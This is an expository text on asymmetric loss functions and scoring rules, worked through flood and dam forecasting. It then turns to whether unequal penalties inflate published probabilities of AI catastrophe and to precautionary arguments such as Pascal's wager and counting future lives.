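A sponsor could go further and ignore thresholds that no reader uses. Flores and colleagues did this for breast cancer, scoring four models only on thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model they had trained to be accurate near 2% had the worst squared error overall but the best score within that range. Under such a rule, however, reports of 10% and 50% get the same score, because both are above every threshold that counts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) contains a more extreme case, a proper rule under which all reports on the same side of the baseline score equally. The engineer who believes 2% could then announce 90% and get the same score. To prevent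 this, the sponsor needs a strictly proper rule, under which only the honest report has the best expected score. The quadratic version of Winkler's rule is strictly proper, and Iacopini and colleagues extend it to whole distributions by applying it to the question "will the outcome be below u?" for every level u and adding up the scores.

### Set the asymmetry from a stated trade-off

Some decisions require a single number, such as how many emergency beds a council should buy to prepare for a flood. Gneiting recommends either telling the forecaster the loss function in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile.

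He showed why this is needed by simulating 100,000 daily prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the expert, knew how the prices were generated and reported the mean. Two others knew nothing, and one always reported 5 while the other always reported 0.05. The forecaster who always reported 0.05 had a slightly lower average absolute error than the expert (0.96 against 0.97), and the one who always reported 5 did best when errors were divided by the forecast (0.87 against the expert's 0.97). When the expert knew which measure would apply and chose the best forecast for it, the expert's average errors fell to 0.86 and 0.75 respectively, lower than those of both other forecasters.

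To choose a LINEX loss function, the sponsor can start with a question about costs: how many complete false alarms would be as bad as one complete miss? On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer of 10 gives an asymmetry parameter a of about 3.3, and an answer of 1,000 gives about 9.0. There is no simple formula for a in terms of R, but a spreadsheet can find it by repeatedly calculating

new a = log[R(exp(−a) + a − 1) + a + 1]

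With R at 10 and a first guess of 3, this gives 3.20, 3.28 and 3.31 before settling at 3.33.

For quantities that don't run from 0 to 1, the sponsor has to say what size of error the ratio applies to. If the penalty for underpredicting a river's crest by two metres is ten times the penalty for overpredicting it by two metres, a is 3.33 divided by 2, or about 1.7 per metre. If the same ratio applies to one-metre errors instead, a is 3.33 per metre, and the margin added to a normal forecast doubles.

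Asking the sponsor what the ratio should be for a second, smaller error helps to check whether LINEX is suitable. If the ratio is 10 for the largest error, LINEX implies a ratio of about 3 for errors half that size. A sponsor who thinks the ratio should be 10 for both would do better with asymmetric squared error, which keeps the ratio constant.

Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, review other ways to choose *a* and know of no general recommendation. They show that trying many values and keeping the one with the lowest loss fails, because LINEX loss is always smallest when *a* is near zero, so the method selects the weakest penalty. They prefer to calculate a measure from the sizes and signs of past errors, plot it against *a*, and look for a bend in the curve. For house prices in New Jersey they found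 two bends, and the predictions at those two values of *a* averaged about the 85th and 99th percentiles. A seller would ask for very different prices at those percentiles, and can't tell from past errors which price would cost less if it were wrong.

### Cressie's calibration for flood heights

Cressie's rule is based on a percentile instead of a cost ratio. It sets a = 3.76/σ, which makes the LINEX forecast equal the 97th percentile of a normal distribution. For a river with an expected crest of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, the forecast is 6.88 metres.

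The 97% is an insurance executive's figure for the share of disaster spending that goes to clean-up. If governments raised the share for prevention from 3% to 6%, the same reasoning would give the 94th percentile and lower the forecast to 6.55 metres, even though a flood would be just as dangerous to someone who relied on the forecast.

Cressie's derivation also uses an approximation that requires a²σ²/2 to be small. But the calibration fixes aσ at 3.76, so this quantity is about 7.1 no matter how small the variance is. An earlier step in the derivation gives a margin of (1/a) log(1 + a²σ²/2), which at this value of a is only 0.56 standard deviations, or about the 71st percentile. The final formula is still exact for a normal distribution, where it can be derived without the approximation.

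The calibration can fail completely for other distributions. With an exponential distribution whose standard deviation is 1 metre, a has to stay below 1 per metre, but the calibration sets it at 3.76. The calibrated value is also too high for the Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists often use for yearly peak levels and which has a limit of about 1.28/σ. Cressie notes that knowing more about the distribution, ideally E[exp(aY)] itself, would improve the calibration.

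Even for a normal distribution, tying *a* to σ makes the relative penalty for a given error depend on how uncertain the forecast is. When σ is 1 metre, the calibrated loss function penalizes a one-metre underprediction about 14 times as heavily as a one-metre overprediction. When σ is 2 metres, the ratio falls to about 3.6, even though the same mistake is no less harmful to the town. Keeping *a* fixed lets the percentile vary instead, and Dixit and colleagues found that the same *a* corresponded to a different percentile in each county. A sponsor has to decide whether to hold the penalties or the percentile constant. A sponsor who wants the 97th percentile can ask for it directly and does not need LINEX.

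### Test the report before publishing it

A degenerate forecast sits near the worst possible outcome whatever the evidence says. Three calculations can detect one:

- Make the worst outcome ten times as likely, and see whether the report moves.
- Double the size of the worst outcome, and see whether the report doubles.
- Recalculate the report with a different loss function that has the same R.

Suppose the council believes there is a 90% chance that nobody will need an emergency bed next year, a 9.9% chance that 100 people will, and a 0.1% chance that 1,000 will. R is the ratio of the penalty for being 1,000 beds short to the penalty for having 1,000 too many. The next table gives the LINEX forecasts for three values of R, with a at 0.0033, 0.0090 and 0.1 per bed. In the second row, the extra probability comes from the chance that nobody needs a bed. In the third row, a stays the same per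 bed.

| Calculation | Expected number | R = 10 | R = 1,000 | R = 3 × 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | 10.9 | 19 | 246 | 931 |
| Worst flood ten times as likely | 19.9 | 81 | 489 | 954 |
| Worst flood displaces 2,000 people | 11.9 | 180 | 1,231 | 1,931 |
| Asymmetric squared error | 10.9 | 57 | 505 | 1,000 |

At the highest ratio, making the worst flood ten times as likely raises the report by only about 2%, so the council would buy nearly the same number of beds whether the forecaster had estimated the risk well or badly. The same change has a large effect on the other two reports.

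Doubling the size of the worst flood adds only one person to the expected number, but it roughly doubles the most extreme report. The reports at the two lower ratios rise even more, by factors of about nine and five. This is because LINEX penalties become more unequal as errors grow. With a at 0.0033, being 2,000 beds short is penalized about 137 times as heavily as having 2,000 too many. So even at R = 10, the LINEX report depends heavily on a guess about the worst flood. This test doesn't work for an all-or-nothing catastrophe, because doubling its size also doubles the expected outcome.

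At the lower ratios, changing the loss function makes the reports two to three times as high. The sponsor's statement that a complete miss is ten times as bad as a complete false alarm is therefore not enough to determine the number of beds, and the council also needs to consider smaller errors. At the highest ratio, the two loss functions give nearly the same report, but only because both reports are close to the worst outcome. Similar reports are reassuring only when they are well below the worst outcome.

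In this example, asymmetric squared error with R = 10 is the best choice if a ratio of 10 is reasonable for errors of every size. The forecast rises from 57 to 101 beds when the worst flood becomes ten times as likely, and only from 57 to 63 when the worst flood doubles. With R = 1,000, the same loss function gives 505 beds, and doubling the worst flood raises that to 1,005. A council whose losses really are that unequal would need good evidence about the worst flood before relying on the forecast.

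### What a cap can and cannot do

A forecaster can guarantee a finite forecast by capping the outcome, as economists proposed in the dispute over climate catastrophes. But when the penalty for underestimating is extremely large relative to the penalty for overestimating, the optimal forecast is close to the cap. The table shows this for a normally distributed crest with a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, treating any crest above the cap as equal to it.

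| a per metre | No cap | Cap at 12 metres | Cap at 20 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 11.7 | 18.8 |

The hydrologist hardly needs to think about the cap when a is 1, but the cap effectively determines the forecast when a is 100. That dependence may be acceptable if 12 metres is the height at which the river would spill into the next valley, since surveyors can measure it. It is much harder to defend if someone picked 12 metres because it seemed safely high.

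Capping the loss can make the optimal forecast drop to 0. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing, a is 100 and the LINEX multiplier b is 1. Without a cap, the optimal forecast is 95%. It stays at 95% with a cap of 10,000 but falls to 0 with a cap of 9,000. Forecasting a 100% chance of failure produces a loss of 99 if the dam holds. When the cap is below about 9,400, the loss from a missed failure is too small to justify an almost certain false alarm.

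Caps can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honest forecasts. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. Decision Science News reports that in 1971 Winkler dealt with this by treating probabilities below 0.1% as 0.1% when calculating the penalty. For a yes-or-no event, anyone who believes the probability is below about 0.27% then gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The sponsor could avoid this by rejecting reports below 0.1%, but forecasters could not then express smaller risks.

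### What to disclose

The forecaster should publish a central estimate alongside a cautious number and say whether the central estimate is a mean or a median. In the flood example, the mean is 10.9 beds and the median is zero.

The forecaster should also publish the loss function as a formula, because sign conventions differ. The formula should come with the value of its parameter, the units and the size of error to which any penalty ratio applies. If there is a cap, the forecaster should state its value, whether it applies to the outcome or the loss, and why the forecaster chose it. The largest outcome on the forecaster's list of possibilities, such as the flood that displaces 1,000 people, acts as a cap and needs the same explanation.

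The council's notice might read: "We expect 11 people to need emergency beds next year, on average, and recommend preparing 57 beds. We chose this number by minimising squared error, weighting a shortage ten times as heavily as a surplus of the same size. We assume that no flood will displace more than 1,000 people." If the council also publishes the three probabilities, a resident who thinks a shortage should count only three times as much as a surplus can redo the calculation and argue for 27 beds.

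## Do unequal penalties inflate estimates of AI catastrophe?

People who publish a probability of human extinction from artificial intelligence seldom state their loss function, so readers cannot tell how much of the number is belief and how much is caution. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that unequal penalties are one of several reasons these numbers may be too high. Under the logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, a forecaster who reports zero for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty and can never make up for it, while one who reports 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance usually loses very little. Nobody has a precise estimate of the risk from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a rational forecaster will report the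 higher end of whatever range seems plausible.

### What the logarithmic score rewards

Suppose a forecaster finds two theories equally plausible. Under one, AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and under the other the chance is 5%. The forecaster's overall probability is the average of the two, 2.55%, and the expected penalty for reporting r is

−0.0255 log r − 0.9745 log(1 − r)

| Report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
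|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.177 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.127 |
| 2.55% | 3.67 | 0.026 | 0.119 |
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.051 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.161 |

Reporting 5%, the higher end of the range, scores about as badly as reporting 1%. The best report is 2.55%, because that is the probability this forecaster believes and the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. If a thousand worlds faced the risk, with each theory true in half of them, an average of 25.5 would suffer the catastrophe.

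In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a proper scoring rule leads an unsure forecaster to report the mean of the range, but object that the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a true belief. For example, a forecaster who thinks the risk is somewhere between one in a million and 10%, and treats every factor of ten in between as equally likely, has a median of 0.03% and a mean of 0.87%. The infinite penalty doesn't cause this difference, because squared error, which never exceeds 1 for a yes-or-no event, also leads the forecaster to report 0.87%.

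A mean of this kind can still be a poor guide to the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that when a risk is small and poorly understood, the final probability often depends mostly on the chance that the assessment is wrong. Suppose an analyst's model puts the risk at one in a million, but the analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall probability is about 0.5%. If a better model lowers the first figure to one in a billion, the overall probability is still about 0.5%. It depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess about model error, and this would be true under any proper scoring rule.

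An improper rule inflates the report even when every penalty is finite. Under asymmetric squared error with a cost ratio R of 1,000, the penalty is at most 1,000, but the forecaster who believes 2.55% does best by reporting 96%. Multiplying the logarithmic penalty by 1,000 whenever the catastrophe happens gives the same report. The infinite penalty for reporting zero does not inflate the report by itself.

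The logarithmic score can raise a report in two other ways. One is rounding. If a site accepts only whole percentages, anyone who thinks the catastrophe is at all possible will report at least 1%, while under squared error a forecaster who believes 0.3% would report zero. The other is fear of a single terrible score. A forecaster who could lose a job over one bad result may care about more than the average. Suppose this forecaster minimises the average of 1 divided by the probability given to whatever happens, a quantity that grows exponentially with the logarithmic penalty. The expected value is p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r), and setting the derivative to zero gives

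r/(1 − r) = √[p/(1 − p)]

When p is 2.55%, the forecaster reports 13.9%, well above the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion would then be too mild. As the fear of underestimating grows, the reported probability approaches 50% rather than 100%. At 50%, the penalty is the same whether or not the catastrophe happens.

Few of the people behind the best-known estimates will be scored this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts because the actual outcomes would not be known for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor note this and raise a different worry. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants may start from them and adjust only a little, so later forecasts could agree more closely without anyone having learned anything about AI.

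### How long it would take to catch an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is practically impossible to tell from forecasters' records whether they inflate small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under squared error.

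The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their records is then luck, since one may have had easier questions. If both answer the same questions, they give identical reports whenever the true probability is 1% or more, and those scores cancel, so the comparison depends only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is lower.

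Write ε for the floor of 1%. When the true probability p is below ε, the exact forecaster's lead on that question is log(p/ε), a negative number, if the event happens, and log[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)] if it does not. Averaging over outcomes and over all values of p gives

average lead per question ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

variance of the lead ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

After N questions the expected lead is N times the average, and its standard deviation is the square root of N times the variance. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, so

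N ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

This calculation assumes that the total lead is normally distributed, which is only roughly true because so few of the relevant events happen. Modeling them as a Poisson process, which is standard for rare events, raises the answer to about 140,000 questions. Around 1,400 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and about seven of those events would occur. Under squared error the number is about 100,000 questions, so the large gap between the two scoring rules also disappears.

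When the two forecasters answer separate questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's formula has the right dependence on ε but omits constant factors. Including them raises their estimate from a hundred million questions to about two billion. Giving both forecasters the same questions therefore shortens the test by a factor of roughly 15,000.

A sponsor needs even fewer questions if it asks only about rare events. If every true probability lies below 1%, 1,400 questions are enough. If the events are really independent one-in-a-million chances, a forecaster who reports 1% for each can be caught sooner. After 300 questions, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events if the reports were right. An insurer with a few hundred similar dams could run this check. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that such overestimates are empirically undetectable is too strong for risks of that kind.

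Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked against repeated outcomes. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it does not, survival is weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. They have given survival probabilities of 90% and 99.9%, so if people are still alive in 2100, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.11.

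A forecaster's good record on other rare events would not rule out an inflated estimate of AI risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe this, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to aliens. Similarly, a forecaster who has learned from hundreds of dams not to overstate the chance of a failure might still overstate the risk from AI.

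### Blame and ridicule

For most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, the reactions of colleagues, employers and journalists probably matter more than a formal score. These reactions also form a loss function, though an unwritten one, and there is no reason to expect it to be proper. A forecaster could expect blame for dismissing a risk that then killed millions and ridicule for raising a false alarm.

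Extinction would leave nobody to blame the forecaster for a low estimate, so fear of blame can raise an estimate only if the forecaster has in mind a disaster with survivors, or people who will criticise a low number before anything happens. People may ridicule or approve of an estimate as soon as they hear it, whatever AI later does. Those reactions can push the estimate up or down, depending on the audience.

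Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the prospect of approval raises estimates among people who work on AI safety. They think a high "p(doom)", slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way for people in that community to show commitment to the cause. A discussion of an earlier survey of the community, in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, offers a similar conjecture, that respondents may have wanted to give answers the survey's author would like, since they knew he considered the risk high.

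AI company executives may have the opposite bias and understate their fears in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Coxon is one witness with strong views about his former employers, and we can't tell from his account how much executives' public statements differ from their beliefs.

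Many researchers have publicly given high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, gives two more figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. The interviewers had approached people through their own contacts and admitted that those with something to say were more likely to agree. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

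To measure social penalties, a researcher could ask half of a group to give estimates under their own names and the other half to give them anonymously. Interviews with volunteers can't isolate these penalties, because volunteers also differ from other researchers in what they believe.

That second difference, selection, can raise an average even if everyone reports honestly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience's mean estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. It compares this with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be worried about it already. The gap may also reflect the slightly different wording of the Harvard question and how much AI advanced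 in the two years between the surveys.

The 2023 survey of researchers came from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. If other sceptics also declined, the survey's estimates of the risk are too high. To guard against this, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact, kept the topic vague in the invitation and paid people to respond, according to its *FAQ*.

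### What the published estimates look like

If fear of underestimating the risk had pushed these forecasts as high as it could, everyone who considered an AI catastrophe possible would report a probability close to 100%. The actual estimates are far lower.

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100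 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median estimated probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that the lower quartile was 1% and the upper quartile 25%, with some answers as high as 100%.

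About 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered some version of the question, or around 760 people, put the risk at 10% or more. Almost 20,000 invitations went out, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The question also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the median of 10% isn't an estimate of extinction alone and can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%.

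The newest figures from the Forecasting Research Institute concern a different event, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute surveyed its panel of experts in May and June 2026 and asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

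| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers pass a version of the test for degenerate forecasts because they change a great deal with the evidence the experts are asked to assume. They also change with the size of the disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters were more pessimistic about this smaller disaster, with a median of 70%.

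Headlines about AI catastrophe are easy to misread because definitions of catastrophe differ so much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if development continued as usual. The study counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so an economic shock could qualify without killing anyone.

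Individual estimates vary at least as much as the medians. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts on the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.

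### Why the spread does not reveal the penalties

Disagreement on this scale rules out the extreme case in which everyone reports near-certainty, but smaller distortions are still possible. The next table divides the odds in four published estimates by the penalty ratio R, to show what the forecasters would actually believe if they had chosen their estimates to minimise asymmetric squared error. When R is 0.1, the forecaster minds a false alarm ten times as much as a missed catastrophe, as someone who fears ridicule might.

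| Published estimate | Belief if R = 0.1 | Belief if R = 10 | Belief if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 3.7% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 24% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 10% (AI researchers, 2024) | 53% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% (Irving) | 91% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

A reader who doesn't know R can't choose between these columns. Two groups can also give different forecasts while holding the same beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Those medians would result if both groups shared the same beliefs and the superforecasters reported honestly, but the experts minded underprediction about eight times as much as overprediction. The ratio would have to be about 200 to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20% in the later project.

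Some evidence suggests that differing beliefs account for much of the disagreement. The two groups in the tournament had the same formal incentives, so the scoring system cannot easily explain why their forecasts differed. They also spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for success, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview beyond AI. For example, someone who expects institutions to handle new technologies badly will naturally give a higher probability of catastrophe. But people with different worldviews may also have different audiences to please, so this evidence doesn't rule out social penalties.

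The change between a forecaster's answers is easier to interpret than the answers themselves. If R stays the same, it multiplies the odds in both answers and cancels when a reader divides one by the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the odds of a catastrophe by 2100 are about 5.4 times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If a single forecaster had given those two answers, the odds they believed would also differ by a factor of 5.4, whether R was 1 or 1,000. R cancels exactly only for loss functions that multiply the odds by a constant, which LINEX does not. It also may not cancel exactly in medians taken over experts with different values of R.

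### The case for giving a number anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep estimates of extinction risk out of government policy. They don't object to such estimates as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects can help governments because forecasters can build up a record on those questions. They worry that officials will impose restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, based on guesses that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions burden. For the same reason, they discuss only why estimates might be too high. They find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and argue that those who call for restrictions carry the burden of proof.

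Defenders of these forecasts, including Hickman, reply that governments can't avoid judgements about the size of the risk. Someone who calls it negligible, or claims that restricting AI would increase it, is also making a forecast, but in words that readers will interpret differently. A number at least lets people see how much they disagree. Many other important risks, including the use of nuclear weapons in a war, lack a good set of past cases, and planners still have to decide how much to spend on them.

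Numbers don't remove all the ambiguity. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would reserve the label for a probability about a thousand times smaller. They disagree with her about how much risk is acceptable, which would have been harder to notice if Khan had said only that she was optimistic.

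Hickman also values seeing how forecasts change. Two people who disagree about extinction can say in advance how much their estimates would change after a particular event, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down a national power grid. If they also give probabilities for the event itself, others can check those within a few years and learn whose picture of AI is more accurate. This doesn't answer the objection that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to extinction.

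It also partly avoids the problem of unknown penalties, provided that the same people answer each time. The AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10%, but the organisation draws a new sample of researchers for each survey, and those who replied in 2024 may have been more worried from the start. A panel that answered the same question every year would give a clearer signal. If its members' attitudes to blame and ridicule stayed roughly constant, a doubling of their reported odds would mean they believed the odds had doubled, even if nobody knew whether the original number was too high.

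## Precautionary arguments about AI when the possible loss has no limit

A council that has to decide whether to reinforce a dam can start from an honest forecast and take the stakes into account afterwards. Suppose reinforcement costs C and would prevent a loss L that will otherwise occur with probability p. The expected loss from doing nothing is pL, so the work is worth paying for when

p > C/L

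The ratio C/L is the action threshold. The table shows what the council should do if the work costs $10 million, depending on which of two engineers it believes.

| Loss if the dam fails | Action threshold | Reinforce if p = 2%? | Reinforce if p = 0.05%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | No | No |
| $1 billion | 1% | Yes | No |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |

As L grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, and the council should reinforce the dam for any positive p. Evidence about the probability can no longer change the decision, which is degenerate in the same way as a forecast stuck at the worst outcome. But the engineers can still report 2% and 0.05%, and readers can see that these estimates differ by a factor of 40. An unlimited loss makes the forecast degenerate only if the forecaster builds the loss into it.

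The probabilities also remain useful for choosing between precautions. If the council can afford to reinforce only one of two dams, and the failure of either would cause the same loss L, then L cancels from the comparison and the council should reinforce the dam that is more likely to fail. This holds for any finite L, however large.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. If the work lowers the probability of failure by d, it is worth doing when d is greater than C/L, the cost of the work divided by the loss from a failure. The original probability matters only because d cannot exceed it. The council therefore has more reason to spend money on a new spillway that would halve a 1% risk than on a 5% risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

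### The catastrophe principle and Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because belief could bring infinite happiness and requires giving up little. The argument works for any positive probability that God exists, so evidence about God's existence is almost irrelevant.

Some precautionary arguments have the same structure. People usually defend precaution with cases such as asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how officials in these cases disregarded a possible harm because scientists had not proved the causal link, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The philosopher Neil Manson analyzed the principle in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). As Turner and Hartzell explain in *The Lack of Clarity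 in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), every version names a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity will cause it, and a remedy. The version that requires the least evidence, which Manson calls the catastrophe principle, applies when the damage would be catastrophic and the activity might cause it, for all anyone knows.

Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle resembles a well-known objection to Pascal. For all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid punishment, so belief could also lead to infinite suffering. Similarly, a precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe, so the principle would require people both to take the precaution and to avoid it.

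The philosopher Alan Hájek found another problem in the wager. Someone who tosses a coin and believes in God only if it lands heads still has some chance of infinite happiness, and half of infinity is infinity, so the coin-tosser's expected reward is the same as the believer's. Similarly, if a dam's failure were literally an infinite loss, a 2% chance of failure and a 0.05% chance would have the same expected loss, and the council could not use expected loss to decide which dam to reinforce first.

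Requiring some evidence of harm avoids Manson's objection but raises the question of how much. Turner and Hartzell point out that a demanding standard would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. They also discuss the weaker wording that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This wording rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify when action is required. The action threshold still supports it, because a measure that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking once the probability of damage passes 10%, which is far short of certainty.

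### Planning for the worst case

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far off, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to do the ordinary calculation properly, and neither requires an unlimited loss. The third raises a harder problem, because without a probability there is nothing to compare with C/L.

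One response is the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Ranking options by their LINEX value leads to the same rule as the asymmetry parameter a grows without limit. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, examines the rule for cases where probabilities are unavailable. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when the probabilities are unknown, the alternatives include outcomes people could hardly accept, and people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to climate change, added that the threat must be credible.

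AI fits the last of Rawls's conditions badly. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice very large gains in money, health and safety. He gives the example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, and most people would think that a mistake. If the worst outcome were extinction, maximin would look much more attractive, but the size of the gains would still matter.

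Sunstein thinks regulators seldom face complete uncertainty and can usually put some bounds on a probability. They can then often decide without a precise estimate. Suppose they believe the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is between 1% and 5%. A measure that would prevent it is worth taking if it costs less than $100 billion and not worth taking if it costs more than $500 billion. They need to know more only if the cost falls between those figures. But Sunstein doubts that anyone has a good basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

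Giving catastrophes special weight makes it hard to allow ordinary trade-offs. If no ordinary benefit can justify any increase in catastrophic risk, people must give up almost everything they do. If some benefit can justify an extra 0.1% risk, people who accept that exchange 100 times face a total risk of about 9.5%, which they might never have accepted in one step. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, illustrates the difficulty by proving impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, prefers to drop the special weight and calculate expected values, and argues that this still supports great caution about new technologies that could transform society.

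### Counting future lives

People who argue that extinction deserves extraordinary precaution often count the people who would never be born. Bostrom gave the best-known figures in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. If civilisation spreads through space and most minds run on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

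With the smaller figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. The next table shows how the number of lives at stake affects a decision. It also shows what would happen if a forecaster mistakenly used that number to set a penalty, dividing it by the 8 billion people now alive to get the cost ratio R.

| Lives at stake | Ratio to people now alive | a | LINEX report if p = 1% | Smallest cut in risk worth a million lives |
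|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | near 0 | 1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10^16 | about 10^6 | 16.6 | 72% | 1 in 10^10 |
| 10^52 | about 10^42 | 101 | 95% | 1 in 10^46 |

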